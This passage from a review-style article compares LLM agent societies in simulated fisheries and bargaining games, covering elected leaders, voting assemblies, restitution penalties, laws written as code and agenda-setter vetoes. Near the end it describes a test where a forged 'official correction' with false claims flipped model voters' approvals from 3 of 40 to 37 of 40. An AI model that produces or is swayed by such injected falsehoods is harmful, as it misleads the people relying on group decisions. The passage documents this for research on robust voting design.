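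Neither reason fits all the results. The first doesn't explain why the pattern also appeared when the leader didn't know it was the leader, since such an agent can't exploit its position on purpose. The second could explain why an altruistic leader fails to help, but not why the group would do worse than with no leader. In two of the three variants, groups with the more altruistic leaders survived less than 67% of the time, compared with 81% for groups without a leader.

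The simulation uses a single call to the model to write the whole planning meeting, with every agent's personality in the prompt, whereas AgentElect's agents write their own messages. The simulated meeting may therefore reflect the model's idea of how a group talks to a selfish or generous leader.

The two studies also differ in what changes along with the leader. In Port of Mars, the same five characters play every game and only the choice of leader changes, so the generous agent keeps contributing to repairs whoever leads. In AgentElect's fixed-leader groups, a new leader brings a new character into a group of neutral agents. Faulkner and colleagues report that GPT-4o's fixed competitive leaders personally took 34.7 tons a round from a lake that holds 100, while fixed prosocial leaders took 4.9. The competitive leader's own fishing may therefore have done more damage than its leadership.

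No single agent in Port of Mars can do that much harm so quickly. A selfish agent can keep its ten coins and complete dirty goals, but it can't take a third of the settlement's health in one round. The selfish leaders there were also fairly mild, because a leader at −15 degrees only just counts as competitive on AgentElect's scale. When Slumbers and colleagues added characters as low as −30 degrees, the groups did worse on health spending, points and equality.

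The two results may therefore be compatible. A mildly selfish leader who presses others to contribute could help a group whose generous members are sure to stay, while a very greedy leader with free access to the stock destroys it. To check this, researchers could keep all four of AgentElect's characters in every group and change only which one leads.

### Elections among agents with a shared goal

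In the experiments so far, an agent could gain by taking more or giving less. Elections can also help a team whose members all want the same thing but get in each other's way. *Leadership as Coordination Control (2026)* draws on older research about human teams to argue that a leader adds value only by providing something the team would otherwise lack. A team of capable members with a clear task may not need a leader.

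*Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this with GPT-4. Three agents in a simulated home had to find items such as juice and chocolate and carry them to a coffee table. Without a leader, they often repeated each other's messages or gave conflicting orders. The researchers added different instructions about leadership and counted the steps needed to finish and the tokens (roughly, pieces of words) that agents sent per step.

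| Instruction to the team | Steps to finish | Tokens sent per step |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 57.75 | 67 |
| Appointed leader | 54.70 | 55 |
| Appointed leader whom others may correct | 50.70 | 63 |
| New leader elected every ten steps | 49.20 | 135 |

In 20 trials of each kind, Guo and colleagues found that teams with elected leaders finished about 10% faster than teams with appointed leaders and 15% faster than teams with no leader. They report that the difference between elected and appointed leaders was significant (t(38) = 1.84, p < 0.05), but this is true only for a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that elections could not slow the team down. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.07. The difference between appointed leaders and no leader could easily be due to chance.

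The comparison also changes more than the method of choosing a leader. Under the election instruction, the other agents should follow the winner's instructions, while the basic appointment instruction has no such rule. Elected leadership rotates, so it can pass to an agent that has just found something useful, whereas an appointed leader holds the role throughout.

Letting the team correct its appointed leader brought most of the improvement that an election did, with less than half as many tokens per step. The difference of 1.5 steps between the two is too small to distinguish from chance. If a team needs to limit its messages, letting members correct an appointed leader may be a better choice than holding an election.

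The voters showed little sign of choosing carefully. One agent supported a teammate because the teammate had found a needed item, but in most cases Guo and colleagues couldn't tell whether a vote was reasoned or random. Agents usually nominated others rather than themselves and agreed quickly. One agent was nominated for a search plan it had never proposed. GPT-3.5-turbo agents ignored the instruction to hold an election.

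### A voting assembly against a single agent

A group can also vote on plans without choosing a leader. Fei, Guo and Xiao (April 2026) introduced SocialSystemArena in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* to compare ways of organizing agents. They turned seven historical institutions into procedures for office and research tasks, and compared each with a single agent.

One procedure imitates the assembly of ancient Athens. An agent proposes a plan, and seven voters with different outlooks, such as a fiscal conservative and a civil libertarian, vote on it at the same time. If a majority approves, another agent carries it out. A court reviews the work only if that agent raises a dispute.

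The researchers used two sets of tasks. PinchBench has 23 short tasks, such as drafting emails and managing calendars. ClaweBench has 104 longer tasks that need several steps. The table shows average scores out of 100. For comparison, it includes the Qin-Han system, a chain of specialized officials modelled on an early Chinese empire.

| Tasks and model | Single agent | Athenian assembly | Qin-Han chain |
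|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench, MiniMax M2.5 | 31.1 | 68.4 | 79.5 |
| PinchBench, Kimi K2.5 | 21.7 | 12.9 | 30.2 |
| PinchBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |
| ClaweBench, MiniMax M2.5 | 45.0 | 42.5 | 49.8 |
| ClaweBench, Kimi K2.5 | 47.3 | 49.8 | 55.0 |
| ClaweBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0 | 15.9 | 25.4 |

The assembly beat a single agent in only two of the six comparisons, and the Qin-Han chain, which has no vote, beat the assembly in all six. The assembly's large gain with MiniMax on PinchBench probably came from dividing up the work rather than from voting, since the chain scored higher there without a vote.

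With Kimi on PinchBench, the assembly's tasks ended after an average of two steps, and 20 of the 23 tasks scored zero. With MiniMax, the average was three steps. Proposing, voting on and carrying out a plan takes three steps, so the Kimi voters may have blocked most plans before anyone could act on them.

Fei and colleagues ran each combination once, so small differences between scores may be noise. The best-performing institution also varied by model. On PinchBench, MiniMax scored highest with a Chinese system that has a review stage, Kimi with a Mongol chain of command, and Gemini with a Japanese system of parallel domains. So a result for one form of organization may not carry over to another model.

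### Why leaderless groups do so differently

SovSim suggests that leaders are dangerous, while AgentElect suggests that they help. Much of the disagreement comes from how differently the groups without leaders performed. With GPT-4o, these groups survived every run in SovSim and none in AgentElect, so a leader could not raise GPT-4o's survival rate in SovSim or lower it in AgentElect.

The table compares the conditions those leaderless GPT-4o groups faced. It includes the original GovSim fishery.

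| | GovSim fishery | SovSim | AgentElect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Sustainable share of a full stock | 10% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Most that one agent can take | Everything | 25% | Everything |
| Growth between rounds | Doubles | Doubles | Random, from 1 to 3 times |
| Reward for what is left behind | No | Yes | No |
| Rounds | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| GPT-4o survival rate | 100% | 100% | 0% |

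Group size alone can determine whether a reasonable-looking harvest per agent exhausts the stock. If every agent takes a tenth of a full stock, SovSim's four agents take 40%, which is safe. GovSim's five agents take half, and the stock refills. AgentElect's eight agents take 80 of the 100 tons. The remaining 20 double to 40 in an average month, and the next harvest empties the lake. GPT-4o's leaderless groups in AgentElect lasted about that long.

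SovSim's payoffs also reward restraint. If all four agents take the sustainable $15, each earns 20 points, but if they take nothing, each earns 30. The limit of $30 means one greedy citizen can't destroy the pool in a single round if the others take $15 each, since $45 would remain.

The baseline is different again in Port of Mars, where leaderless groups survived most games but not all, so a leader could either help or harm. The baseline also depends on the model. In AgentElect, leaderless groups of Gemini agents lasted much longer than those of GPT-4o agents.

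The leaders also do different jobs. An AgentElect leader helps the group plan and talk, which a SovSim boss or king can't do. A boss's only extra power is to move last, while a king also has unlimited access to the stock. Gemini's king used these powers to correct the others' mistakes, but most kings used them to take more.

The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap. In AgentElect, the fixed competitive leader has no cap on its catch and seeks more than the others. Groups of GPT-4o agents under this leader collapsed much like those under a bad king.

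### What an election for king would show

None of these researchers let agents elect a king. An experiment that did could show whether electing the leader makes strong powers safer, or whether a cap on the leader's catch is still necessary.

Adding only a vote to SovSim would give voters little to choose between, because its four agents run on the same model and have no assigned characters. The candidates could run on different models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose kings behave very differently. Some groups would elect a king from these candidates, others would get one by lottery, and a third set would elect a boss with the usual $30 limit.

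If elected kings preserved the pool much more often than kings chosen by lottery, the voters would be picking restrained leaders. If both kinds of king usually destroyed the pool while elected bosses did not, the cap would matter more than the vote. In Hamman and colleagues' experiment, elected allocators with binding power mostly used it for the group's benefit, which gives some reason for optimism.

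The prospect of losing the next election might restrain a king, but only if the pool lasts until then. GPT-4o-mini's kings usually end the game in the first round, so a later vote could not restrain them. Voters would need to recognize the danger before the first harvest, perhaps from how the candidates behaved in an earlier game without a king.

The experiment could also test whether an election makes the peasants more trusting. They act before the king does, so their first catch can't be a response to anything it has done in office. Researchers could give two sets of groups the same king and tell only one set that they had elected it. If GPT-5's peasants took less from the pool when they believed they had elected the king, the vote would have improved cooperation without changing the leader.

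## Voting on catch limits, penalties and laws

Agents can also vote on rules directly, without choosing a leader. The effect of the vote depends partly on what happens to an agent that ignores the result. In the simulations below, winning rules range in strength from a sentence that agents read before they fish to a law that the software carries out every round.

### A shared policy in plain words

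In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), ten agents fish a shared lake and vote on a community policy every round. Each agent chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to that effort and to the number of fish in the lake. An agent must eat a fixed amount per round and starves if its balance falls below zero. The prompts omit how effort turns into fish and how quickly the fish population regrows, so the agents have to work this out from results.

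After fishing, each agent sees information about others' efforts and balances, and may punish one other agent by reducing its balance. The paper describes punishment as costly to the punisher, but its parameter table sets the cost at zero, so punishing may have been free in practice.

Each agent then proposes a short written policy for the group. Once the proposals are in, each agent votes for one of the distinct proposals by copying out its text. The winner, presumably the proposal with the most votes, goes word for word into every agent's prompt for the next round. Agents judge each other's compliance when they decide whom to punish, and no software checks whether they follow the policy.

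The study's simple programmed agents each propose a number and adopt the median, in line with the median voter theorem. Votes on wording don't tend towards the middle in this way. Ten agents could propose ten slightly different sentences that all recommend an effort of 0.6, split their votes among them, and end up with a policy that only two or three agents chose.

### Four starting conditions and seven models

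Gupta and colleagues tested altruistic and selfish agents in a scarce lake, with a growth rate of 0.2, and a rich lake, with a growth rate of 0.6. With the published capacity of 300 fish, at most 15 fish can regrow per round in the scarce lake and 45 in the rich one, or 1.5 and 4.5 per agent. Altruistic agents start with a personal strategy such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish agents start with one such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". The researchers also tested groups that were half altruistic and half selfish.

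They ran each combination ten times with each of seven models, for up to 50 rounds per run. A run ended when the lake collapsed or the first agent starved, so fishing too much or too little could end it.

In the scarce lake, groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer when they started out altruistic. Smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting attitude. But the only statistically significant difference between models was between Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o.

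The models differed more clearly in the rich lake. DeepSeek-R1 groups often came close to the 50-round limit and lasted significantly longer than groups of any other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups usually lasted about 30 rounds. Some groups of smaller models did better when they started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes fished so little that they starved. The model accounted for about 28% of the variation in survival time, and the starting attitude for about 2%.

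In the sample policies, both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o agents began by proposing that everyone fish at full effort, mistakenly believing that the lake could sustain it. DeepSeek-R1's policy had dropped to 0.6 by round 10. GPT-4o's was 0.9 in round 10, 0.8 in round 20, and 0.6 only in round 30. GPT-4o's samples look more like a slow correction than the essentially unchanged targets that Gupta and colleagues describe.

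### The vote without imitation, but with punishment

To find out what kept groups alive, the researchers switched off the vote, the agents' ability to learn from successful peers, or both, in simulations with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. The table shows the average number of rounds survived. The researchers did not publish the figure for the full version directly, but it can be calculated from the average over all four versions.

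| | No shared policy | Policy chosen by vote |
|---|---|---|
| No learning from peers | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Learning from peers | 17.6 | about 23.0 |

The vote added about 11 rounds when agents couldn't learn from peers and about 5 when they could. Groups that only voted lasted longer than groups with the full set of mechanisms. Gupta and colleagues suggest that imitation can make selfish groups unstable, because agents copy whoever is doing well in the short term. The benefit also varied by model. With the vote alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups of the other two models lasted 32.3.

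This design separates the effect of voting from that of imitation, but not from that of punishment, which apparently stayed on in all four versions. An agent reads the winning policy both when it chooses its effort and when it decides whom to punish. The policy might have led agents to fish less directly, or it might have given them a common standard for punishing those who fished too much. The distinction matters because the team's programmed agents overfished sooner once the researchers disabled punishment in round 15.

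Running the same four versions without punishment would settle that question, but it wouldn't show whether the agents needed to vote at all. To test that, researchers could give some groups a policy drawn at random from their own proposals.

### Taking the fish back

A shared policy works only on agents that respond to it. *Restitution Over Deterrence*, an abstract for ICML 2026, reports that when researchers added one greedy outsider to a fishing group, the fish were gone within two to three rounds. Social pressure did not prevent this.

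The researchers then let the group penalize an agent by majority vote. The penalty immediately returned that agent's catch to the lake. Results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight runs and p-values below 0.015. Ejecting the outsider or returning the catch after a delay worked less well.

An example with GovSim's standard lake suggests why. If the lake holds 100 tons of fish, four members take 10 tons each and an outsider takes 50, the remaining 10 tons double to 20 before the next round.

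| Group's response | Fish left to regrow | Fish at the start of the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Ejects the outsider, who keeps the catch | 10 | 20 |
| Returns the 50 tons at once | 60 | 100 |
| Returns the 50 tons after regrowth | 10 | 70 |

Ejecting the outsider prevents another raid but doesn't repair the damage from the first. With only 20 tons left in the lake, the four remaining members will empty it if they each try to take their usual 10. They could save the lake by not fishing for two rounds, while the stock grows from 20 tons to 40 and then to 80. Few groups of agents in these studies have been that patient. Restitution repairs the damage before it compounds, but the outsider can raid again, and the group would then have to vote again. Combining the two penalties might work better than either alone.

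Restitution also doesn't depend on the outsider's cooperation. In Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups, a GPT-4o-mini agent reduced its catch after the others complained, but an adversarial agent has no reason to respond to complaints. However, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone.

The main comparison is between a vote with strong powers and conversation with no powers, so the gain may come from the power to reverse a catch rather than from voting itself. In the example, software that automatically returned every ton above 10 would have the same effect, and so would an appointed official who used the power well. A vote is more flexible than a fixed limit, but a majority could misuse it. Three members could sanction a fourth who had done nothing wrong and then fish the returned tons themselves.

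Groups might do better still if they agreed on penalties before anyone fished. The fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) allows this by starting with a round in which agents can send messages but not harvest.

### Laws that run as code

Rehm gave agents much broader powers in the September 2026 simulation GovSim-SelfGovern. Five agents share a lake of 100 units, and the fish double each round up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units a round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings and drops out permanently if they run out.

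After each harvest the agents talk, and each may propose one law.

1. The agent writes the law as a short function in the programming language Python. The law can change catch limits, penalties, savings, a shared treasury, or who is still a member.
2. The software tries the law on a copy of the current situation. It rejects laws that create resources out of nothing, or that set a catch limit too low for an agent to survive on. The author gets up to two chances to fix an error.
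3. Voters see a one-sentence summary, written by the same model that plays the agents, and a list of what the law would change right now. They don't see the code.
4. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs again every round until the group repeals it.

Unlike the winning agendas in Faulkner and colleagues' elections, a law here binds even the agents that voted against it.

Rehm's main measure is "intact-community survival", the share of runs that reach round 12 without any agent starving. The name is misleading because members the group votes to remove don't count as starved, so a group that expels four of its five members and keeps the last one alive still counts as intact.

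Self-government seemed to help when fish were plentiful. The lake could supply 50 units a round, and the agents needed only 35. Without laws, 21 of 40 runs succeeded (52.5%), compared with 30 of 40 with laws (75.0%). The p-value for this difference alone is 0.035, but it is 0.21 after correcting for the six comparisons that Rehm made, so the result is promising but far from certain.

The overall gain also depends heavily on a few models. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for nearly half of it, going from no successes in five runs without laws to four with them. Four other models improved by one or two runs each, GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time with or without laws, and Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one.

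Catch limits were the most common type of proposal and the most likely to pass. When fish are plentiful, any limit from 7 to 10 units per agent feeds everyone and lets the fish population recover. Nobody tested a limit imposed by the experimenter, so the gain could come more from enforcement than from the vote.

Rehm also ran two harsher versions. In one, the lake's capacity shrinks to 65, so five agents can just survive if they save some of the early surplus. Success was 5% with or without laws. In the other, which Rehm calls fatal, capacity shrinks to 56, and success rose only from 0% without laws to 2.5% with them.

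### A lake that can feed four

The fatal lake can supply 28 units a round, because the 28 left behind double back to 56. Each agent needs 7 units a round, so four agents need exactly 28 and five need 35. Splitting 28 equally among five would give each agent only 5.6, so no catch limit can both feed all five and sustain the lake. The group must remove a member, draw on resources from outside the lake, or let someone starve.

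Suppose the lake has just reached 56 units, nobody has any savings, and all five agents keep taking 7 each. The first harvest leaves 21 units, which double to 42. The second leaves 7, which double to 14. The third fails because the agents try to take 35 units and only 14 are left.

Delay makes the choice steadily harsher.

| Fish at the start of the round | Agents the lake can feed indefinitely | Members who must go |
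|---|---|---|
| 56 | 4 | 1 |
| 42 | 3 | 2 |
| 14 | 1 | 4 |

The runs fit this arithmetic fairly well. All seven runs that first removed a member in rounds 0 to 2 reached the end without starvation, compared with one of the six that first did so in round 6 or later. Rehm treats this as suggestive, since the groups that acted early may already have been doing better.

### A dictator, more reasoning or a reserve

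Rehm tried three changes to the fatal game, running each version 40 times. In one, a "dictator" could enact any valid law without a vote. In another, agents used extended reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem at length before answering. In the third, the treasury started with 100 units.

| Version of the fatal game | Runs without starvation | Agents left at the end, on average | Laws enacted per run |
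|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 2.5% | 0.45 | 3.7 |
| Dictator | 15.0% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| Majority rule with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 | 10.6 |
| Majority rule with a reserve | 27.5% | 1.40 | 5.0 |

The dictator and majority-rule groups differed in more than who decided, so the apparent advantage of concentrated power may have other causes. Under majority rule, all five agents could propose laws, and they made 631 valid proposals. In the dictator groups, only the dictator could propose laws, and there was no vote. These groups made 131 valid proposals, about a fifth as many, and enacted all of them, ending up with slightly fewer laws than the majority-rule groups. The software also does not let agents remove a dictator, so the dictator could expel others at no risk to itself.

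A fairer test would let all five agents propose laws and give one removable agent the final say. Rehm suggests testing a dictator with extended reasoning, which would show whether more and better proposals help a single ruler as much as they help a majority.

Even without these problems, the evidence that a dictator helps is weak. The difference from majority rule has a p-value of 0.062, and the average number of agents left at the end hardly changed. Four of the six successful runs under a dictator came from one model, Qwen 3.5 122B, and the other two came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Qwen did much better than it had under majority rule, where its agents failed in all five runs and passed none of the 50 laws they proposed that could remove members.

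Under the existing voting system, agents approved 62% of all proposals with extended reasoning, compared with 24% without it. Agents removed members in all eleven successful runs.

The reserve solved the problem with much less harm. Five agents fall short by 7 units a round, so a reserve of 100 units can cover the gap for 14 rounds, which is longer than the whole run. All five agents remained in ten of the eleven successful runs.

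But agents had to pass a law to pay out the money, and only three of the eight models ever succeeded. One group enacted a law meant to top up poor agents, but it never deducted the payment from the treasury. The law passed its test because no agent was poor then. Whenever an agent later needed help, the software cancelled the payment.

### Why the group voted no

The agents in the fatal game could usually come up with the idea of removing a member. Under majority rule, they proposed 118 laws that removed specific members in tests, and passed two.

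Some of this opposition was self-protection. Agents that a law would remove voted for it 6% of the time. But agents it would spare voted for it only 18% of the time, so the opposition did not come only from those facing removal. A unanimity rule would have made such laws even harder to pass, because each agent facing removal could have vetoed them.

Agents also voted against laws they had written themselves. Nearly all removal laws used an impersonal rule, such as "remove the newest members", so the author might not know who would be affected until the software tested it. In the fatal game without extended reasoning, authors voted for their own removal law 66% of the time when it applied only to others, and 19% of the time when it applied to them too.

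The voters may sometimes have had good reason to refuse. Of the 118 laws, 91 would have removed at least two members at once, although a full lake of 56 requires only one removal. Some of these laws were probably too harsh, and others may have come so late that nothing milder would have worked.

Only one of those 91 passed, and it produced the only successful run under majority rule. In round 5, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent proposed removing four of the five members, including itself. The law passed by three votes to two, with three of those four voting for it and the only agent it spared voting against it. The law was described as a "fair lottery", but its code sorted members by how long they had been in the game.

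### The same law on different ballots

Removal laws passed more often when the ballot listed no victim. The software tested laws only on the current situation, so the ballot's list of effects left out any removal that depended on a condition not yet met, such as a very low stock. In the three versions of the fatal game that included voting, 34% of laws with a deferred removal passed, compared with 6% of those with a listed victim.

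Deferred laws might have been better, or their voters might have been in a different situation, so Rehm edited one real law for a controlled test. If the stock falls to a set threshold, the law limits everyone's catch and removes any agent that can't meet its needs. With a high threshold, the removal happens at once, and the ballot lists the agent to be removed. With a threshold of 10 units, the removal happens later, if at all, and the ballot lists no effects. Agents running on the eight models cast about 2,400 votes on these and related versions.

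The law to remove a struggling agent was supported by 8.3% of voters when the ballot named the victim and 54.7% when the removal was deferred. For comparison, Rehm wrote versions that helped the agent instead. These got 60.1% with immediate effect and 63.0% when deferred. Support for removal was therefore about 52 percentage points lower than support for help when the effect was immediate, but only about 8 points lower when it was deferred.

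These are shares of individual votes, so they don't directly show how often a group of five would pass the law. The models also differed greatly. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted no all 60 times on the immediate version and yes all 60 times on the deferred version, while GPT-5.4 Nano rejected both almost every time.

Most voters noticed the removal. The one-sentence summary mentioned it, and two-thirds of the voters who read that summary described the removal in their reasons. When Rehm showed voters the full code instead, 80% described it. Support for the deferred law fell from 74% with the summary to 35% with the code, but it remained far above support for the immediate law, which fell from 12% to 4%.

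The first test changed two things at once, because the immediate version also named the victim. A follow-up separated them.

| | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal happens now | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal is deferred | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing had a larger effect on support than naming did. Naming an agent mainly affected that agent's own vote. When a deferred law named the voter, support fell from 54% to 15%, but when the law named someone else, support fell only from 56% to 51%.

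A removal that might happen later is a milder threat than one that happens today, so it is somewhat misleading to treat the immediate and deferred laws as the same removal presented in two ways. Across the whole study, groups enacted 66 deferred removal laws, and only 24 were followed by a member's removal in the same run. Voters who preferred a deferred law may have expected never to have to use it.

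### What voters need to see

A ballot that makes a law easier to pass isn't necessarily better, because it can also raise support for an unnecessary law. When Rehm told voters that fish were plentiful and nobody had to leave, 49% supported deferred removal, compared with 3% for immediate removal. In the fatal situation, where a removal was necessary, deferral raised support by less, from 18% to 55%.

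The deferred law in the experiment would not have saved the lake either, because it takes effect only when the stock falls to 10 units. By then, even if only one agent remained, taking 7 units would leave 3, which would double to only 6, too few to take 7 again. Voters could not tell from an empty list of effects that the expulsion would come far too late.

The most obvious improvement is to test each law before the vote. The software could run it with the lake full, half empty and nearly empty, and list who would have to leave in each case. This would also have exposed the welfare law that never paid anyone. The drop from 55% to 33% after naming the victim suggests that such a ballot might make removals harder to pass, but the votes would reflect what the law does.

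A lottery might address the self-interest problem more honestly than deferral. The group would vote on whether to remove one member, and the software would draw the name only after the vote. Each agent would then face a 20% chance of removal if the vote passed, compared with near-certain starvation if nothing changed. A selfish agent would have good reason to vote yes, unless it already knew it would be the one removed. Rehm's unnamed ballots don't test this, because voters could still work out from the published catches who was at risk.

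The rest of the voters' instructions needs as much care as the list of effects. In a separate experiment with 5,760 votes on a simpler removal law, Rehm added short notes to these instructions. Without a note, 34% of agents in the fatal situation accepted their own removal. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The duty note also promised that sacrifice would "be rewarded at the end of the game", so it did not appeal to duty alone.

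Support for removing someone else fell by 10 percentage points when agents saw a note that the removed agent would not survive. It fell by 28 points when the note required evidence of a violation and a prior warning, which the law on the ballot did not provide. Designers who want to protect members from arbitrary expulsion could therefore write such requirements into the rules. These requirements are safest in the software that checks each law, because a note can only influence votes.

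False information can reverse a model's vote. In a small test on Qwen 3.5 Flash, Rehm searched for a message that would do this when fish were plentiful. The most effective one imitated an official correction and falsely claimed that the lake was failing, that the removed agent had agreed to go, and that it would receive support afterwards. Approval rose from 3 of 40 votes to 37. A voting system for agents would need to keep official facts about the lake in a part of the ballot that no agent can edit.

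## Agenda control, majority rule and unanimous agreements

Fishery agents often settle on a catch limit without a formal vote. One suggests a number in the group chat, a few others support it, and the agents then record an agreement in their memories. A binding vote would hold every agent to the limit, but it would also give a lot of power to whoever writes the proposal.

### Quotas that nothing enforces

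In AgentElect, few agents explicitly supported the final number from the altruistic leader who raised its proposed quota from 4.1 to 5.5 tons each. Emma, Luke, Noah and Olivia had backed Jack's earlier request for 6 tons, the last three in nearly the same words. Only Luke replied to the offer of 5.5, calling it a fair compromise and ending the conversation. Kate and Liam said nothing in the published exchange.

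Under a quota of 5.5 tons each, eight agents can take 44 tons, which is sustainable at average growth only if the lake holds at least 94 tons. Faulkner and colleagues don't report that month's stock or the catches that followed, so we can't tell whether the quota was sustainable or whether the agents kept to it.

If the leader's first number, 4.1 tons, was the sustainable share at average growth, the lake held about 83 tons. With a quota of 5.5 tons, and the remaining fish doubling after each harvest, the stock would then fall to 78, 67 and 46 tons. The fourth harvest would leave about 2 tons, too few for the simulation to continue.

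The agents promised to watch the stock and lower the quota if necessary, but such promises don't always work. In the group that kept a 5-ton quota while its fish stock fell to 76 tons, seven of the eight members had joined a committee to monitor the fish's growth.

Agents can also show restraint together and still deplete the lake. In one published harvest report, all eight agents caught exactly 2 tons, which suggests they were following a shared limit. But the lake held only 21 tons, so their combined catch of 16 tons left 5, which grew to about 7. At average growth, the group would have had to stop fishing altogether for the lake to recover.

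Apparent unanimity may be weak evidence of agreement when agents copy each other. In a group with the deceptive prompt, nobody rejected a proposed quota of 1 ton. Luke suggested a committee to run a fund for struggling members. Noah, Olivia and Liam then repeated Luke's message almost word for word, each volunteering for the committee.

A conversation can also end before everyone has agreed. One leader, Kate, suggested a quota of 5 tons per agent, with the option to trade for up to 2 more. Three agents supported the plan, but the chat ended before Noah, Olivia or Liam had spoken. Jack, whose 50-ton catch had helped prompt the discussion, never replied to the plan.

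In another group, Jack defended a 10-ton catch but also asked for "clear, enforceable quotas and real consequences". Julia preferred peer accountability to punishment, and Luke agreed.

### One offer and three votes

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, studied binding votes. Three agents each represent a constituency and try to get it as many points as possible. One of them, the agenda setter, chooses a single final offer, and all three vote on it. The offer needs two yes votes under majority rule and three under unanimity. If it fails, each constituency gets a fallback payoff.

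The table shows one game that agents running on Qwen3-Next-80B played under unanimity. The requesting party is the agent that would lose from the setter's favourite plan. Before the offer, this agent publicly asked for a different plan.

| Plan | Setter | Requesting party | Third party | Total | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 | 51 |
| Setter's offer | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 | 33 |
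| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 | 47 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 | 41 |

The setter ignored the request and offered the plan worth 77 points to its own constituency. The requesting party voted no because its constituency would have received 33 points instead of 42. Although the other two voted yes, everyone got the fallback.

Under majority rule, the same votes would have passed the offer two to one, for a total of 181 points instead of 125. But the veto under the unanimity rule protected the worst-off constituency, since the lowest payoff was 41 under the fallback and would have been 33 under the offer.

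The outcome was poor when measured by missed deals, because the requested plan would have left all three constituencies better off, by 44 points in total. However, the party that cast the veto had asked for that plan and never got to vote on it. It could only choose between 33 points and 42.

The setter caused the loss. The other compromise would have given its own constituency 57 points, 16 more than it got, and left the other two better off than under the fallback. A purely selfish setter who expected the veto would therefore have offered that plan. Romer and Rosenthal's theory assumes a setter who knows which proposals will pass, but this setter chose as if the vote did not matter.

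The conflict between the total and the lowest payoff also depends on whether constituencies can transfer points to each other. If the setter's constituency could give 10 of its 77 points to the requesting party's constituency, the payoffs would be 67, 43 and 71, all above the fallback. The three could also divide the 181 points as 55, 62 and 64, which would give each constituency more than the requested plan would. Ali's agents could not transfer points.

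### Majority rule passed more deals, all at someone's expense

Ali used GPT-4.1 agents to compare the two voting rules in 18 games, each with eight possible plans. The constituencies' interests were aligned in six games and conflicted in the other 12. In each game with conflicting interests, only one plan was a mutual gain, meaning it left every constituency better off than the fallback would.

The setter made an opening offer, and the other two agents responded with counteroffers. Each game then continued twice under each rule, once with the setter seeing only which plans the others had named and once with it also seeing their messages. This gave 24 final offers per rule in the games with conflicting interests.

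| Result in conflict games | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Offers passed | 15 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Passed offers that cost one constituency points | 15 | 0 |
| Passed offers that were mutual gains | 0 | 2 |

When interests were aligned, the groups always passed the best plan under both majority rule and unanimity. Across all 18 games, the lowest payoff was about 5 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100 under unanimity than under majority rule.

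The protection seems to have come mostly from the higher threshold, because requiring three yes votes would have blocked all 15 deals that the majority passed. The setters rarely adapted to the stricter rule, and offered the compromise in only two of their 24 final offers under unanimity. The other agents never suggested it in their counteroffers.

People in Tremewan and Vanberg's experiment usually reached an equal split under unanimity, but they had more chances to make offers than Ali's groups. Those groups had only one final offer, so they couldn't recover from a bad one.

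### Better offers, same voters

To find out why setters missed the compromise, Ali reused the GPT-4.1 games and asked for new final offers without holding a vote. Ali also showed some setters how many constituencies each plan would benefit, reminded them how many votes they needed, and told them to assume that agents vote for gains and against losses. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, setters offered the compromise once without this help and nine times with it.

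Ali then tested a smaller version of the help with Qwen in games like the one in the first table. Each game had four plans, two of which were mutual gains. Qwen had already passed a screening test. It found its own highest payoff in 11 of 12 questions and voted correctly in all 12 test votes, so it could read the payoffs and respond sensibly to an offer.

In each of two experiments, Ali drew 60 new games and gave two copies of the setter the same payoffs and request. One copy also saw how many constituencies would gain from each plan.

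| Experiment | Mutual gains passed without counts | Mutual gains passed with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the copy with counts got a reminder of the three-vote rule | 1 of 60 | 37 of 60 |
| Both copies got the same reminder | 6 of 60 | 31 of 60 |

The second experiment is the better test of the counts' effect, because the two copies of each game differed in nothing else. The share of games in which a mutual gain passed was about 42 percentage points higher with counts (95% interval 19 to 59). In 26 games, a mutual gain passed only in the copy with counts, and in one game it passed only in the copy without them.

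In the second experiment, the voters made no mistakes, without seeing the counts. They unanimously approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the requesting party vetoed all 83 that would have harmed its constituency. That party had also asked for a mutual gain in every game. Every missed deal therefore came from the setter's choice of offer.

Even setters with counts produced a mutual gain in only 31 of 60 games, compared with about 30 expected from picking one of the four plans at random. Setters without counts did far worse than chance because they usually offered the plan that gave their own constituency the highest payoff. Always putting the requested plan to a vote would have offered a mutual gain in all 60 games.

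A group that requires unanimity might therefore benefit from letting every member put a plan on the ballot. The software could also remove any plan that makes someone worse off, but only if it knows everyone's payoffs. Ali gave the agents exact figures and a short list of plans. Real negotiators often have neither and may exaggerate their losses to get a better deal.

Ali tested the counts with only one model and only under unanimity. Stronger models may anticipate vetoes without help. A setter running on one model might also misjudge how agents running on another will vote.

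### Agreements with payments

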